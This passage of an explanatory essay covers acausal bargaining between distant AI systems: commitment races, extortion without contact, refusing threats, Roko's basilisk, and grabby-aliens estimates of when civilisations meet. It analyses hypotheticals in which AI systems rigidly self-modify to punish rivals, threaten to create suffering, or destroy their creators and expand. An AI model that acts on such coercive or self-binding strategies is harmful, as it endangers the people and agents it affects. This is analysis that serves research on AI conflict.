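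Treutlein proves that this outcome can still be a dependency equilibrium, meaning that each agent's choice is best given what it believes that choice implies about the others. The first agent will accept 2.5 if it takes its own refusal as evidence that the second will do harm. The formal theory therefore allows coercion, but Treutlein doubts that coercion belongs in ECL, where nobody issues an explicit threat. The threat point also requires that agents can bind themselves to harmful acts they would not otherwise choose, and that their victims give in, which rational victims arguably should not do. But nobody in ECL actually bargains either, and Treutlein still uses bargaining theory to study it, so he accepts that threats might be relevant too.

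### Leaving the compromise

Even a compromise that benefits everyone can fail if some agents would do better with a smaller deal among themselves. In another of Treutlein's examples, agents A and B each have three options: produce 3 units for their own goals, 2.5 for each of A and B, or 2 for each of A, B and C. Agent C can produce 3 units for itself or 0.5 for each of A and B. Without cooperation, each agent gets 3.

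The Nash solution gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67, although C does nothing for the other two. A and B could get 5 each by ignoring C, so they have a reason to leave. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same weakness here. A compromise in which A and B get 5 each and C gets 3 would be stable, because no group could make all its members better off by leaving.

A smaller deal can also harm those it leaves out. Suppose that without cooperation, A and B each produce 5 units for themselves, and each also happens to produce 5 for C. C produces another 5 for itself, so A and B get 5 each and C gets 15. If A and B then turn to a goal they share, they get 8 each, but C's total falls to 5. A compromise among all three could instead give A and B 6 each and C 17, which would be better for everyone than not cooperating. A and B will refuse it because they can get 8 each from their own deal, and no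 arrangement that leaves C with at least 15 can match that.

Treutlein proves that if contributions from different regions add up, a stable compromise always exists, provided the agents left out respond by making their own deals rather than threats. But a stable compromise may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated, as in C's case. He suggests setting each agent's disagreement point at the best it could do alone if the others made whichever efficient deals were worst for it. C's disagreement point would then be 5 instead of 15.

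C's loss is not AI conflict as defined earlier, because A and B gain from the deal that causes it. But it could give C a motive to threaten them in order to prevent the deal.

### Demanding too much

Capable agents can lose all the gains from cooperation by making incompatible demands. In a simple game that illustrates this, two agents can share 100 units, and each commits itself to a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands total 100 or less, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

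Suppose one agent believes that the other will ask for 30 with probability *r* and for 50 otherwise. If the first agent asks for 50, it is certain to get 50. If it asks for 70, it succeeds only when the other asks for 30, so it can expect 70*r*. Asking for 70 is better whenever *r* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. If both agents believe that *r* is 0.75, each expects 52.5 from asking for 70, so both ask for 70 and get nothing.

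Each agent acted sensibly on its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) uses this distinction to explain why intelligent agents may not avoid conflict even though it is harmful. A strategy can be the best available under uncertainty and still turn out badly for everyone. Larger losses from failure discourage large demands but don't rule them out. If each agent also loses *c* units when they fail to agree, asking for 70 is the better choice when *r* exceeds (50 + *c*)/(70 + *c*). With *c* at 100, an agent would have to be more than 88 per cent confident that the other will ask for 30.

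Accurate beliefs would not always prevent failure either. Imagine a large population in which three sevenths of agents ask for 30 and four sevenths ask for 70. Those who ask for 30 always get it, and those who ask for 70 succeed three times in seven, so they also average 30. Asking for 50 would average only about 21. No agent can gain by changing its demand if it takes the others' demands as given, yet in about a third of pairings both agents ask for 70 and get nothing.

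The similarity that makes cooperation possible at a distance could also help agents compromise. Suppose an evidential agent assigns probability *s* to the other agent reasoning as it does and making the same demand. If *r* is 0.75 in all other cases, asking for 70 has an expected value of 52.5 × (1 − *s*), so a 5 per cent chance of matching is enough to make 50 the better demand. Even an agent certain that any dissimilar agent would ask for 30 should ask for 50 if *s* is above 29 per cent.

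However, this works neatly only because the game is symmetrical and 50 is the obvious fair share. Alice and Bob have different resources and goals, so even if they reason alike, it isn't clear which demand by Bob would be equivalent to Alice's. DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will reason alike about bargaining. Two agents might accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or in which evidence they notice. There is also no single best bargaining method for all of them to discover, because how well a method works depends on whom an agent meets.

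### Commitment races

In the demand game, an agent that learns the other has bound itself to ask for 70 does best by asking for 30. Each agent would therefore like the other to take its demand as given. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push agents into binding themselves too early. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their current options through malice. Such agents will bully others when they expect to gain from it, and will give in to bullying when resisting would leave them worse off. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins because the other must then swerve to avoid a crash.

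Agents that exchange no signals can still race to commit first. The order depends on whether an agent binds itself before or after working out what the other will do, not on clock time. Suppose an AI system models a distant system in detail, finds that the other has bound itself to demand 70, and settles for 30. The distant system moved first in this sense, even if it came into existence a billion years later, because it committed without considering how the other system would respond. Learning about other agents therefore helps an agent avoid a clash, but it also lets their commitments determine what the agent does.

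No real agent can think through every possibility before it commits, so it has to decide when to stop thinking. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this decision harder. If many distant agents are modelling an agent's thoughts and acting on what they find, that agent cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. One way to commit early is to become updateless, which amounts to making many commitments at once.

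In the worst case, both agents make commitments without knowing about each other, and those commitments clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they learn about each other and end up in all-out war. In the Alice and Bob example, the two solutions differ by less than 0.2 units for Bob, but an agent rigidly committed to punishing bullies would fight over even a small excess. This could happen to an AI system with good values as easily as to one with bad values.

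Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem. One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee the disaster and make a better commitment. He replies that the system has a reason to commit before it is wise enough to foresee the disaster. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. Another objection is that any system rash enough to accept the argument for committing at once would also accept many other silly arguments for urgent action, and so would be too incompetent to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but thinks nobody should count on it.

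### Proposed ways out

One proposal is for agents to make conditional commitments, such as cooperating if and only if the other does. This can solve a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer the same cooperative outcome and only need assurance that the other will cooperate. DiGiovanni points out that bargaining differs because the agents want different efficient outcomes. For example, Alice can promise to follow the Nash solution if Bob does, while Bob promises to follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if Alice does, which leaves them without a deal.

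An agent could instead ask for a fair share and sometimes refuse larger demands, refusing more often the more unfair they are. If it considers 50 fair, it can accept a demand of 70 slightly less than five times in seven. The agent demanding 70 then gets a little less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing from the demand. This policy also works better than rigid punishment when agents disagree slightly about what is fair. If one agent asks for 52 and the other thinks the first should get 48, the other can accept about 92 per cent of the time.

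But the policy deters only agents that take it into account. DiGiovanni observes that an agent using it won't adjust its demand to what others ask for, because it doesn't want to be exploited. Others may refuse to adjust for the same reason, and commit to demanding 70 because they believe most agents will give in. The reference entry *ultimatum game*, which discusses a suggestion by Yudkowsky about fair division, says that nobody has derived a formal solution for two agents that each do what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and neither agent has an obvious way to commit first.

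Yudkowsky has also proposed that agents with different ideas of fairness each start from the outcome they consider fair and then offer a series of concessions. Every concession is worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other, so neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. The agents eventually reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than conflict.

DiGiovanni explains why an agent might refuse to take part in the procedure. A misaligned AI system might expect a well-aligned one to back down rather than fight. If both adopt the procedure, the well-aligned system no longer risks a damaging fight, so it may demand more than it otherwise would. The misaligned system would foresee this and opt out. The well-aligned system could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard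 to verify.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist distant influence by not simulating the other side before making its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then made only the weaker claim that the method might keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

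*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) disputes other writers' hope that advanced AI systems will avoid these problems by being updateless, which would let them follow the best policy without rushing to commit to it. DiGiovanni gives the example of two updateless agents that both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, since using it would weaken their bargaining positions. They are then back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once, and they crash if each starts out confident that the other will swerve.

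Another danger is that an agent becomes updateless before it has thought of some important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that such an agent should revise its starting beliefs when it becomes aware of something new, and then follow the policy it would have chosen with those revised beliefs. In their example, a driver plays Chicken against an opponent that predicts her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. At first she assumes that the opponent will always respond in its own best interest, so she plans never to swerve, expecting the opponent to predict this and swerve.

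Then the opponent drives straight at her, and she realises for the first time that it might be an agent that never swerves. If she now thinks she should have given this a probability *p*, her original plan was worth −10*p*, while a policy of swerving when the opponent doesn't was worth −1. An open-minded agent therefore swerves if *p* is above 10 per cent, while a closed-minded one keeps to its plan and crashes.

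An ordinary opponent can exploit an open-minded driver. If it predicts that its boldness will make her think of the new possibility and swerve, it will drive straight at her. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into an opponent that really never swerves. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation. Their proposal does not determine what the revised beliefs should be, and they leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can predict a fixed policy more easily.

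Open-mindedness helps agents that clash because one of them overlooked another reasonable idea of fairness, but not agents that have both considered every possibility and still expect the other to yield. DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than greedy demands, which makes greedy demands riskier. He is unsure whether this holds for every AI system, since some may have values so unlike ours that they consider the risk worth taking.

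## Threats between agents without contact, and the case for refusing them

An agent willing to risk conflict can demand a large share of the gains from cooperation, and it can also threaten to leave the other agent worse off than if they had never interacted. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which counts such threats among the agential s-risks, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000. But if he refuses, pressing the button only costs Alice money, so he has a reason to pay only if he thinks she would press it anyway.

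Alice can tell Bob what she wants, see whether the money arrives and let him watch her press the button. Two AI systems could do none of this if no signal could travel between their regions. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question on an internet forum, describes a way one might still threaten the other, in which the agents simulate each other, as in acausal trade, and one uses the prospect of harm to influence the other's actions.

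### The steps of a threat without contact

In the earlier example of acausal trade, one system reduced suffering in its own region on condition that a distant system made art. To turn this trade into a threat, the first system would plan to create suffering in its region unless the second made art. The threat produces art only if every step works:

1. The threatener infers that a suitable target exists. The target must be able to provide what the threatener wants, and it must care about what happens in the threatener's region. If it cares only about its own region, the threat can't touch it.
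2. The threatener adopts the policy of creating suffering unless the target makes art. A causal agent has no reason to do this, because nothing it does can affect the target.
3. The target predicts the policy, including what the threatener demands. This fails if the target never thinks about such agents, cannot model them well enough, or can imagine so many of them that it doesn't know which to obey.
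4. The target decides that complying is better than refusing. This fails if it has a policy of refusing threats.
5. The threatener predicts whether the target complied, since it will never see the art. This fails if its model of the target is too crude to distinguish a target that complies from one that doesn't.
6. If the threatener predicts a refusal, it pays the cost of creating the suffering. If it would save its resources instead, and the target can foresee this, the target has no reason to comply.

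Complying is pointless unless the threatener's prediction depends on what the target does. If the threatener would make the same prediction whether or not the target complies, the target can keep its resources and will be treated no worse. So the target must know both that a threatener exists and how accurately the threatener can predict it.

An agent also seems to have little reason to carry out a threat that nobody observes. A blackmailer with compromising photographs of twenty people may gain by publishing one person's, because the other nineteen then have more reason to pay. A distant system has no such observers to influence, and its target has already decided by the time the system acts.

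Whether a threatener carries out a threat after the target refuses depends on its decision theory. A causal agent would save its resources. An evidential agent that was certain of the target's refusal would do the same, unless its action was still evidence about what other targets do. An updateless agent would carry out the threat if the policy had been worth adopting beforehand, because targets that predict accurately comply only with agents that would follow through. An agent that had physically bound itself to the threat would carry it out whatever its decision theory.

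Threats without contact therefore come mainly from agents that reason acausally. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that there is no clear selection pressure towards such reasoning, and that some reinforcement learning algorithms favour acting as a causal agent would in problems like Newcomb's. If advanced AI systems behaved this way, few would make threats without contact.

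### When a threat pays

Suppose the target loses 10 units if it meets a demand, and the threatener gains 10. If the threatener carries out the threat, it loses 2 and the target loses 30.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | +10 | −10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −2 | −30 |

If the target complies with probability *p*, and the threatener always punishes a refusal, the threat is worth 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2 to the threatener, who therefore benefits from making it if *p* is above 1/6. In general, the chance of compliance must exceed *c*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is what the threatener gains from compliance and *c* is what it loses by carrying out the threat. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and would pay $500 to press the button, so she needs the chance of compliance to be more than one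 in three.

The harm of 30 does not appear in the threatener's calculation, but it makes the target more likely to give in. The threatener therefore has a reason to look for something the target hates that takes few resources to produce. If the target cares about suffering, this could be large-scale suffering.

### Why refuse

If the threatener knows that a target will refuse, it can expect only to lose 2 by threatening. The same reasoning applies in a thought experiment familiar to philosophers, in which an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. No threat can now move him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

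Some decision theorists think that an agent can get this protection without a drug. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other agents' predictions. Such an agent considers how its response to threats affects which threats others make. Yudkowsky and others who favour such theories conclude that the agent should not give in. Most of this reasoning also applies to an updateless agent.

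*On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains why he thinks their theory is wrong and why it has struggled to persuade academic philosophers. The disagreement matters most when a threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat. An agent using causal decision theory would then give in, because losing 10 is better than losing 30. An agent with a policy of refusing would accept the loss of 30, because the same policy has spared it other threats.

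Refusing threats is worthwhile only if it deters enough threateners. Let *f* be the share who threaten regardless, perhaps because they committed to threatening before considering how targets would react. Suppose that every threatener threatens a target known to comply, and that target loses 10 each time. A target known to refuse loses 30 to each threatener in the share *f* and nothing to the rest, an average of 30*f* per threatener. Refusing is therefore the better policy if 30*f* is less than 10, or *f* is below 1/3.

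With 100 threateners and an *f* of 20 per cent, the target loses 1,000 in total if it complies and 600 if it refuses. But 20 threateners carry out their threats if it refuses, and none do if it complies. Each of those 20 cases is an AI conflict that leaves both sides worse off than if there had been no threat. The best policy for the target can therefore lead to more deliberate harm. This is one reason for interest in making threats less damaging, for example by giving an agent a harmless extra goal for threateners to target.

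Larger harms make refusal harder to justify. If the harm is 300 instead of 30, refusing is better only when *f* is below 1 in 30. In Alice and Bob's case the limit is 1 in 10, because the harm is ten times the demand.

The target could also refuse most of the time instead of always, as in the earlier proposal for dealing with unfair demands. If it complies slightly less than one time in six, a threatener still loses on average by making threats. Against threateners that can't be deterred, the target's average loss falls from 30 to about 26.7, and the policy is better than always complying as long as *f* is below 37.5 per cent. The improvement is small because the threatener loses so little by carrying out the threat. If it lost 10 instead of 2, the target could comply almost half the time without giving it a reason to make threats.

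### Threateners that misjudge their targets

A policy of refusing threats protects an agent only from threateners that know it has the policy. Suppose a threatener has 20 possible targets and cannot tell them apart. It gains 10 units from each target that complies and loses 2 by punishing each one that refuses. If four comply, threatening all 20 is worthwhile, because the threatener gains 40 units and loses 32. If only three comply, it gains 30 and loses 34. Whether a particular target is threatened therefore depends on how the others behave.

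Better prediction lets threateners select their victims, but it doesn't completely protect agents that refuse. Suppose threateners misjudge one in ten of the targets that would comply and one in ten of those that would refuse. If more than about 2 per cent of all targets would comply, a target predicted to comply has a greater than 1/6 chance of doing so. A few compliant agents can therefore keep threats worthwhile against every agent that a threatener might mistake for them.

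How much this hurts an agent that refuses depends on whether the threatener learns the truth. The threatener might commit itself using a rough model and later build a better one or meet the target. The target then suffers for the threatener's early mistake. With an error rate of one in ten, refusing is better than complying only if *f* is below about 23 per cent, compared with a third if there are no errors. With an error rate of one in four, refusing has no advantage even if every threatener tries to avoid targets that refuse.

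If the threatener makes only one prediction, its errors favour refusing. A threatener that mistakes a refusing agent for a compliant one will believe its demand has been met and have no reason to punish. But a compliant agent mistaken for a refusing one may give up its 10 units and still suffer the harm. This situation is more likely between agents that will never meet, though even they might improve their models over time.

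### Threateners that commit first

If a target refuses threats regardless of what the threatener might do, the threatener's best response is to leave it alone. But a threatener can likewise bind itself to make threats regardless of what its targets do, so that their best response is to comply. If neither side adapts, the threatener makes its threat, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the harm. DiGiovanni's objection to unconditional fair demands therefore applies to refusing threats as well.

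Supporters of refusal reply that the target should ignore any commitment the threatener has made to carry out its threat. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled onto the road by chance, because refusing to swerve would not stop boulders from falling. But if someone pushed the boulder because they expected drivers to swerve, swerving rewards them, and the driver should treat the boulder like any other threat. In the same way, an agent should gain nothing by making itself as unthinking as a boulder in order to extort others.

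The two kinds of boulder are hard to tell apart. An agent with this policy gives threateners a reason to disguise themselves as forces of nature, or to send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate. A driver can look up the hill to see whether anyone is standing there, but an agent reasoning about another region would have to work out from theory alone whether an immovable threatener became immovable in order to influence agents like itself.

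The number of threateners and targets may also matter. A single target that faces many threateners has good reason to refuse them all, since each concession encourages the rest. Many governments give this reason for not negotiating with terrorists. A single threatener with many targets has good reason to punish anyone who refuses, because if it gained a reputation for leniency, its other targets would refuse too. Without contact, an agent's reputation is whatever others can predict about its policy. A large universe would contain vast numbers of both threateners and targets, so neither side would have the clear advantage that a lone threatener or a lone target has.

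Targets share an interest in refusing, because each refusal makes threats less profitable against all of them. If they reason alike, each one's refusal is evidence that the others refuse too. Shared norms against extortion would also encourage refusal. These are reasons to expect *f* to be small, but the argument for refusing depends on its value, which nobody knows how to estimate.

### Threats and hard bargains

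An agent that refuses threats but accepts trades has to be able to distinguish them. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong defines extortion by comparing four outcomes: the target surrenders, the threatener carries out the threat, it lets the matter drop, or it never makes the threat at all. The last of these is the default. In extortion:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener, and worse than the default for the target.
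- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than dropping it or never making it.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

The last condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining, since a buyer who walks away leaves the seller no worse off than if they had never met. The condition about the threatener's losses rules out cases like a bank warning a borrower to repay a mortgage or lose the house. The bank would take the house for its own benefit anyway, so a borrower who ignored the warning as extortion would lose it. Even a fair threat can be extortion under this definition. Armstrong suggests that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement might count, depending on what one takes as the default.

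People often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it obvious that Cuba should have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought it just as obvious that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each could see the other as departing from normal behaviour. The default can be unclear even in cases of blackmail. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a large sum seems to be a blackmailer. But if the couple happened to be in the background of another picture, he could say that he was charging them for the favour of suppressing it.

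On Earth, norms settle many of these disputes. Armstrong thinks that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. Distant agents have no shared history that could give them a default. Suppose that the art-loving system already relieves suffering in its own region for its own reasons, then decides to continue only if the other system makes art. This is a threat to withdraw relief if the relief is the default, but an offer to trade if the default is a region full of misery. An agent that strictly refuses threats would reject the deal in the first case and might welcome it in the second, even though each side does and receives the same things in both.

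Two well-meaning agents could lose the gains from cooperation if each believed that it had made a fair offer and that the other was extorting it. If they had also committed to punishing extortion, the mistake would be as dangerous as any other clash of commitments.

### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

Agents could use a bargaining rule that gives little reward for making threats, rather than relying on each agent to spot them. The Nash solution with a threat point instead rewards agents for having a more damaging fallback. Treutlein suggests that ECL researchers look at 2022 work by Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, on rules that resist threats.

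Diffractor tests such a rule by asking whether anyone can profit from a new way to destroy what others value. In one example, a factory sits upstream of a fishery. The factory chooses how to operate, and the fishery can only pay the factory.

| What the factory does | Factory | Fishery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its favourite method | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Uses a cleaner method | 30 | 40 | 70 |
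| Dumps waste in the river | 38 | −50 | −12 |

The cleaner method produces the largest total, so under either of the following rules the factory uses it and the fishery pays. An older rule, for agents that can pay each other, starts from the outcome of a hypothetical fight in which each side tries to beat the other by as much as possible, then divides equally what they gain by settling. If the factory could not dump waste, this rule would give it 55.5 and the fishery 14.5. Because it can, the factory gets 79 and the fishery loses 9, even though the factory doesn't want the disaster that dumping would cause.

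Diffractor proposes that the fishery pay just enough to persuade the factory to give up its favourite method. The factory gets 41 and the fishery gets 29, whether or not dumping is possible. When both sides can act, the proposal averages two cases, with each agent moving first in one of them. The agent that moves first expects the other to do whatever is best for itself, and extracts as much as it can by paying the other to cooperate. On average, each agent receives:

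½ × *T* + ½ × (*E*₁ − *E*₂)

Here *T* is the largest total the two can produce together, *E*₁ is the most this agent could extract by moving first, and *E*₂ is the most the other could. In the example, *T* is 70, the factory could extract 41 and the fishery 29, so the factory again gets 41. A weapon that harms the other side regardless of what that side does cannot raise the amount its owner extracts, because it reduces the total by as much as it reduces what the other side would accept as payment.

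The protection is weaker against harm that depends on what the victim does. If the factory could ruin only the fishery's plans that didn't suit it, it could still increase its own share. But its profit would be limited by what it gained from the fishery's obedience, and would not grow with the amount of harm. Threats between distant agents are conditional in this way, so the weakness affects the cases that matter most here. Diffractor later reported a different rule that avoids the problem, but described it as unfinished.

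The rule has other gaps. Agents without contact cannot pay each other. Diffractor extended the rule to cover such agents, but there is no proof that a solution always exists. Some bargaining problems have several solutions, so the agents would still have to choose among them. The rule also protects an agent only if its counterpart follows it, and a threatener that has already committed to a larger demand has no reason to do so.

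### Roko's basilisk

The best-known claim about a threat without contact is Roko's basilisk, named after the forum user who proposed it. The argument is that a future superintelligence would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it, so people today should help. Here time prevents contact instead of distance, because the AI can't send messages into its own past. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, wrote that moderators of the forum LessWrong heard about once a month from a new user worried about this or something similar. When others explained why there was no need to worry, the user would often reply with a special case the explanation had not covered.

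The conclusion does not follow, because the steps that fail most easily between distant agents fail here too. No one today can model a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it would carry out the punishment, and the AI would know this. By the time it existed, people would already have made their choices, so punishing them would use resources without changing anything. A policy of punishment could benefit the AI only if people had detected the policy and acted on it.

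We also don't know what such an AI would demand. For every imagined AI that punishes people for not helping it, there might be another that punishes them for helping its rival. Others might want to protect people, or have no interest in the past at all. Helping to create one makes others less likely, so obeying one imagined threat could mean defying another.

How well known an idea is today has little to do with which AI systems will exist or what they will want. This weakens the reply, made by some worried readers, that these possibilities need not cancel out because the original version is simpler and better known than its opposite. Even if one demand were slightly more likely than the rest, a person would still need a reason to think that obeying it would change what the AI did. Willingness to obey can also make someone a target, because a threat of this kind is worth making only against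 people who would give in to it.

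## How likely a meeting with another expanding civilisation is

Whether an AI system from Earth ends up sharing a border with another expanding civilisation depends on how far away the nearest one starts and when it sets out. People can only estimate both from indirect evidence, mainly when in the universe's history we appeared and the fact that nobody has seen such a civilisation.

The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, and most seem to be older than the Sun. If even a tiny fraction had produced civilisations that spread between galaxies, some should have reached us by now. This mismatch between the number of stars and the lack of visible aliens is called the Fermi paradox.

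*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) gives an example of what the apparent absence of aliens can rule out. If one civilisation arose for every 10 billion stars, the observable universe would hold about a trillion, and at least one would almost certainly have colonised the Milky Way. If one arose for every 10²⁰ stars, there would be about a hundred, and distance and timing could explain why none has arrived. If one arose for every 10³⁰ stars, we would almost certainly be alone. The absence of aliens rules out the first case but hardly distinguishes the second from the third, and there would be other civilisations to meet only in the second.

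### How far a civilisation can reach

The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today are gradually moving out of range. The observable universe extends about 46.5 billion light-years in every direction, measured by where galaxies are now. Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, puts the region we can still affect at about 4.5 per cent of that volume, which gives it a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years.

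Only light could get that far. If a probe regularly stopped at galaxies to refuel and regain its speed, its range would be proportional to that speed. It could reach about 13 billion light-years at 80 per cent of light speed and about 8 billion at half light speed. Finnveden gives a round figure of 10 billion light-years for the faster probe. Without refuelling, the faster probe would slow from 80 to 56 per cent of light speed over 10 billion years.

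Civilisations that start expanding earlier can reach much more of the universe. One that set out 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume now open to us, while one that sets out 10 billion years from now could reach only 15 per cent of it. Finnveden estimates that travel between groups of galaxies will become impossible in about 100 billion years, and Cook estimates 150 billion. After that, each civilisation will be confined to the groups it already occupies. Our group has just over 50 galaxies.

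Two civilisations can meet even if neither could ever reach the other's home, because each covers part of the distance. If both left today at 80 per cent of light speed, they could meet if they started up to about 26 billion light-years apart. Others may have left long ago, so Finnveden's simulation includes every galaxy within 40 billion light-years.

Contact could also be one-way. According to Cook, the volume that will eventually be visible from Earth is about 2.5 times what is visible now. Earth's descendants might therefore watch a distant civilisation spread without ever being able to reply.

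### The model of expanding civilisations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how close other expanding civilisations are. Its "grabby" civilisations spread in all directions at the same steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep it unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. A civilisation like ours, which sees no others, cannot arise in space that a grabby civilisation already holds.

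Even if most civilisations never expand, Hanson and colleagues argue that a few exceptions would be enough, because they would end up with most of the universe. Cook points out that an AI system might also destroy the civilisation that built it and then expand in its place.

The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and the speed at which they spread.

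Hard steps are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may have been one. The chance of completing one hard step in time *T* is roughly proportional to *T*, and the chance of completing *n* in order is roughly proportional to *T*ⁿ. If a planet stays habitable ten times as long as Earth, its chance of producing intelligent life is ten times Earth's if there is one hard step and a million times Earth's if there are six. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

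Earth's history gives a rough value for *n*. On planets where all the hard steps happen in time, each step and the time left over at the end have the same average length, however unlikely the step was. Earth will have been habitable to complex life for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives an *n* of 3.9. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

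With this many hard steps, we seem to have arrived very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should arise there, far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11 per cent even if that limit were 10 billion years.

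Humanity seems to have appeared early in the period when civilisations could arise. One possible explanation is that expanding civilisations will fill space before much more of that period has passed. After that, no new civilisation could arise under an empty sky, so any civilisation in our position must appear early. Hanson and colleagues therefore take our early date as evidence that expanding civilisations exist and will meet each other soon, in cosmic terms.

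"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often expanding civilisations appear. It assumes that Earth has some chance of producing one within about ten million years, and that our place in the order of arrival isn't special. Today's date is then close to a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. This holds even if we never expand, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, even if they never jump.

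Because we see no alien civilisations in the sky, Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding ones spread at more than half the speed of light. Suppose a civilisation began a billion years ago and has spread at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light has reached everything within a billion light-years, but it has occupied only an eighth of that volume. Observers in the other seven eighths could see it. If it had spread at 90 per cent of light speed, it would have occupied 73 per cent of the volume, leaving only 27 per cent for such observers. We are therefore unlikely to see fast expanders even if there are many of them, whereas slow ones would usually cover an area of sky much larger than the full moon.

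Together, these values imply that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If Earth produces one, it could meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, assuming that civilisations stop expanding where they meet. Most of these galaxies would be much smaller than the Milky Way, which has about as many stars as a thousand average galaxies.

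The expansion speed affects the size of these territories much more than the date of the meeting. In the model, halving the speed also halves the distance between neighbours, so they meet at about the same time, but each holds an eighth as many galaxies. The number of hard steps affects the date more. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates for the time until a meeting runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 190 million to 880 million years.

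At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, territories of this size would put neighbouring civilisations roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Their model's simplified cosmology leaves out the acceleration of the universe's expansion, so any two civilisations can eventually meet. Neighbours at these distances could still meet if acceleration were included. Civilisations would have to be about a thousand times rarer than in the sparsest of these estimates before acceleration kept them apart.

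The nearest other expanding civilisations would therefore be in other galaxies. The Milky Way would have had even one other civilisation of any kind only if more than 10,000 civilisations never expand for each one that does.

### What our own existence tells us

The model treats our date as a random draw, but people disagree about what it is drawn from. That choice affects the estimated likelihood of a meeting more than any of the astronomy does.

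Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers, so we favour hypotheses on which more observers are in our position. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called a reference class, so we favour hypotheses on which a larger share of that group is in our position.

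Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely beforehand. In a crowded universe, each large region produces 1,000 civilisations, and 100 of them are in a position like ours, with a similar date, a similar planet and no sign of other civilisations. In a sparse one, each region produces ten civilisations, and two are in a position like ours. Under the self-indication assumption, we weight each universe by the number of civilisations in our position, 100 against two, which makes the crowded universe about 98 per cent likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, we weight each by the share of its civilisations in our position, 10 per cent against 20 per cent, which makes the crowded universe about 33 per cent likely.

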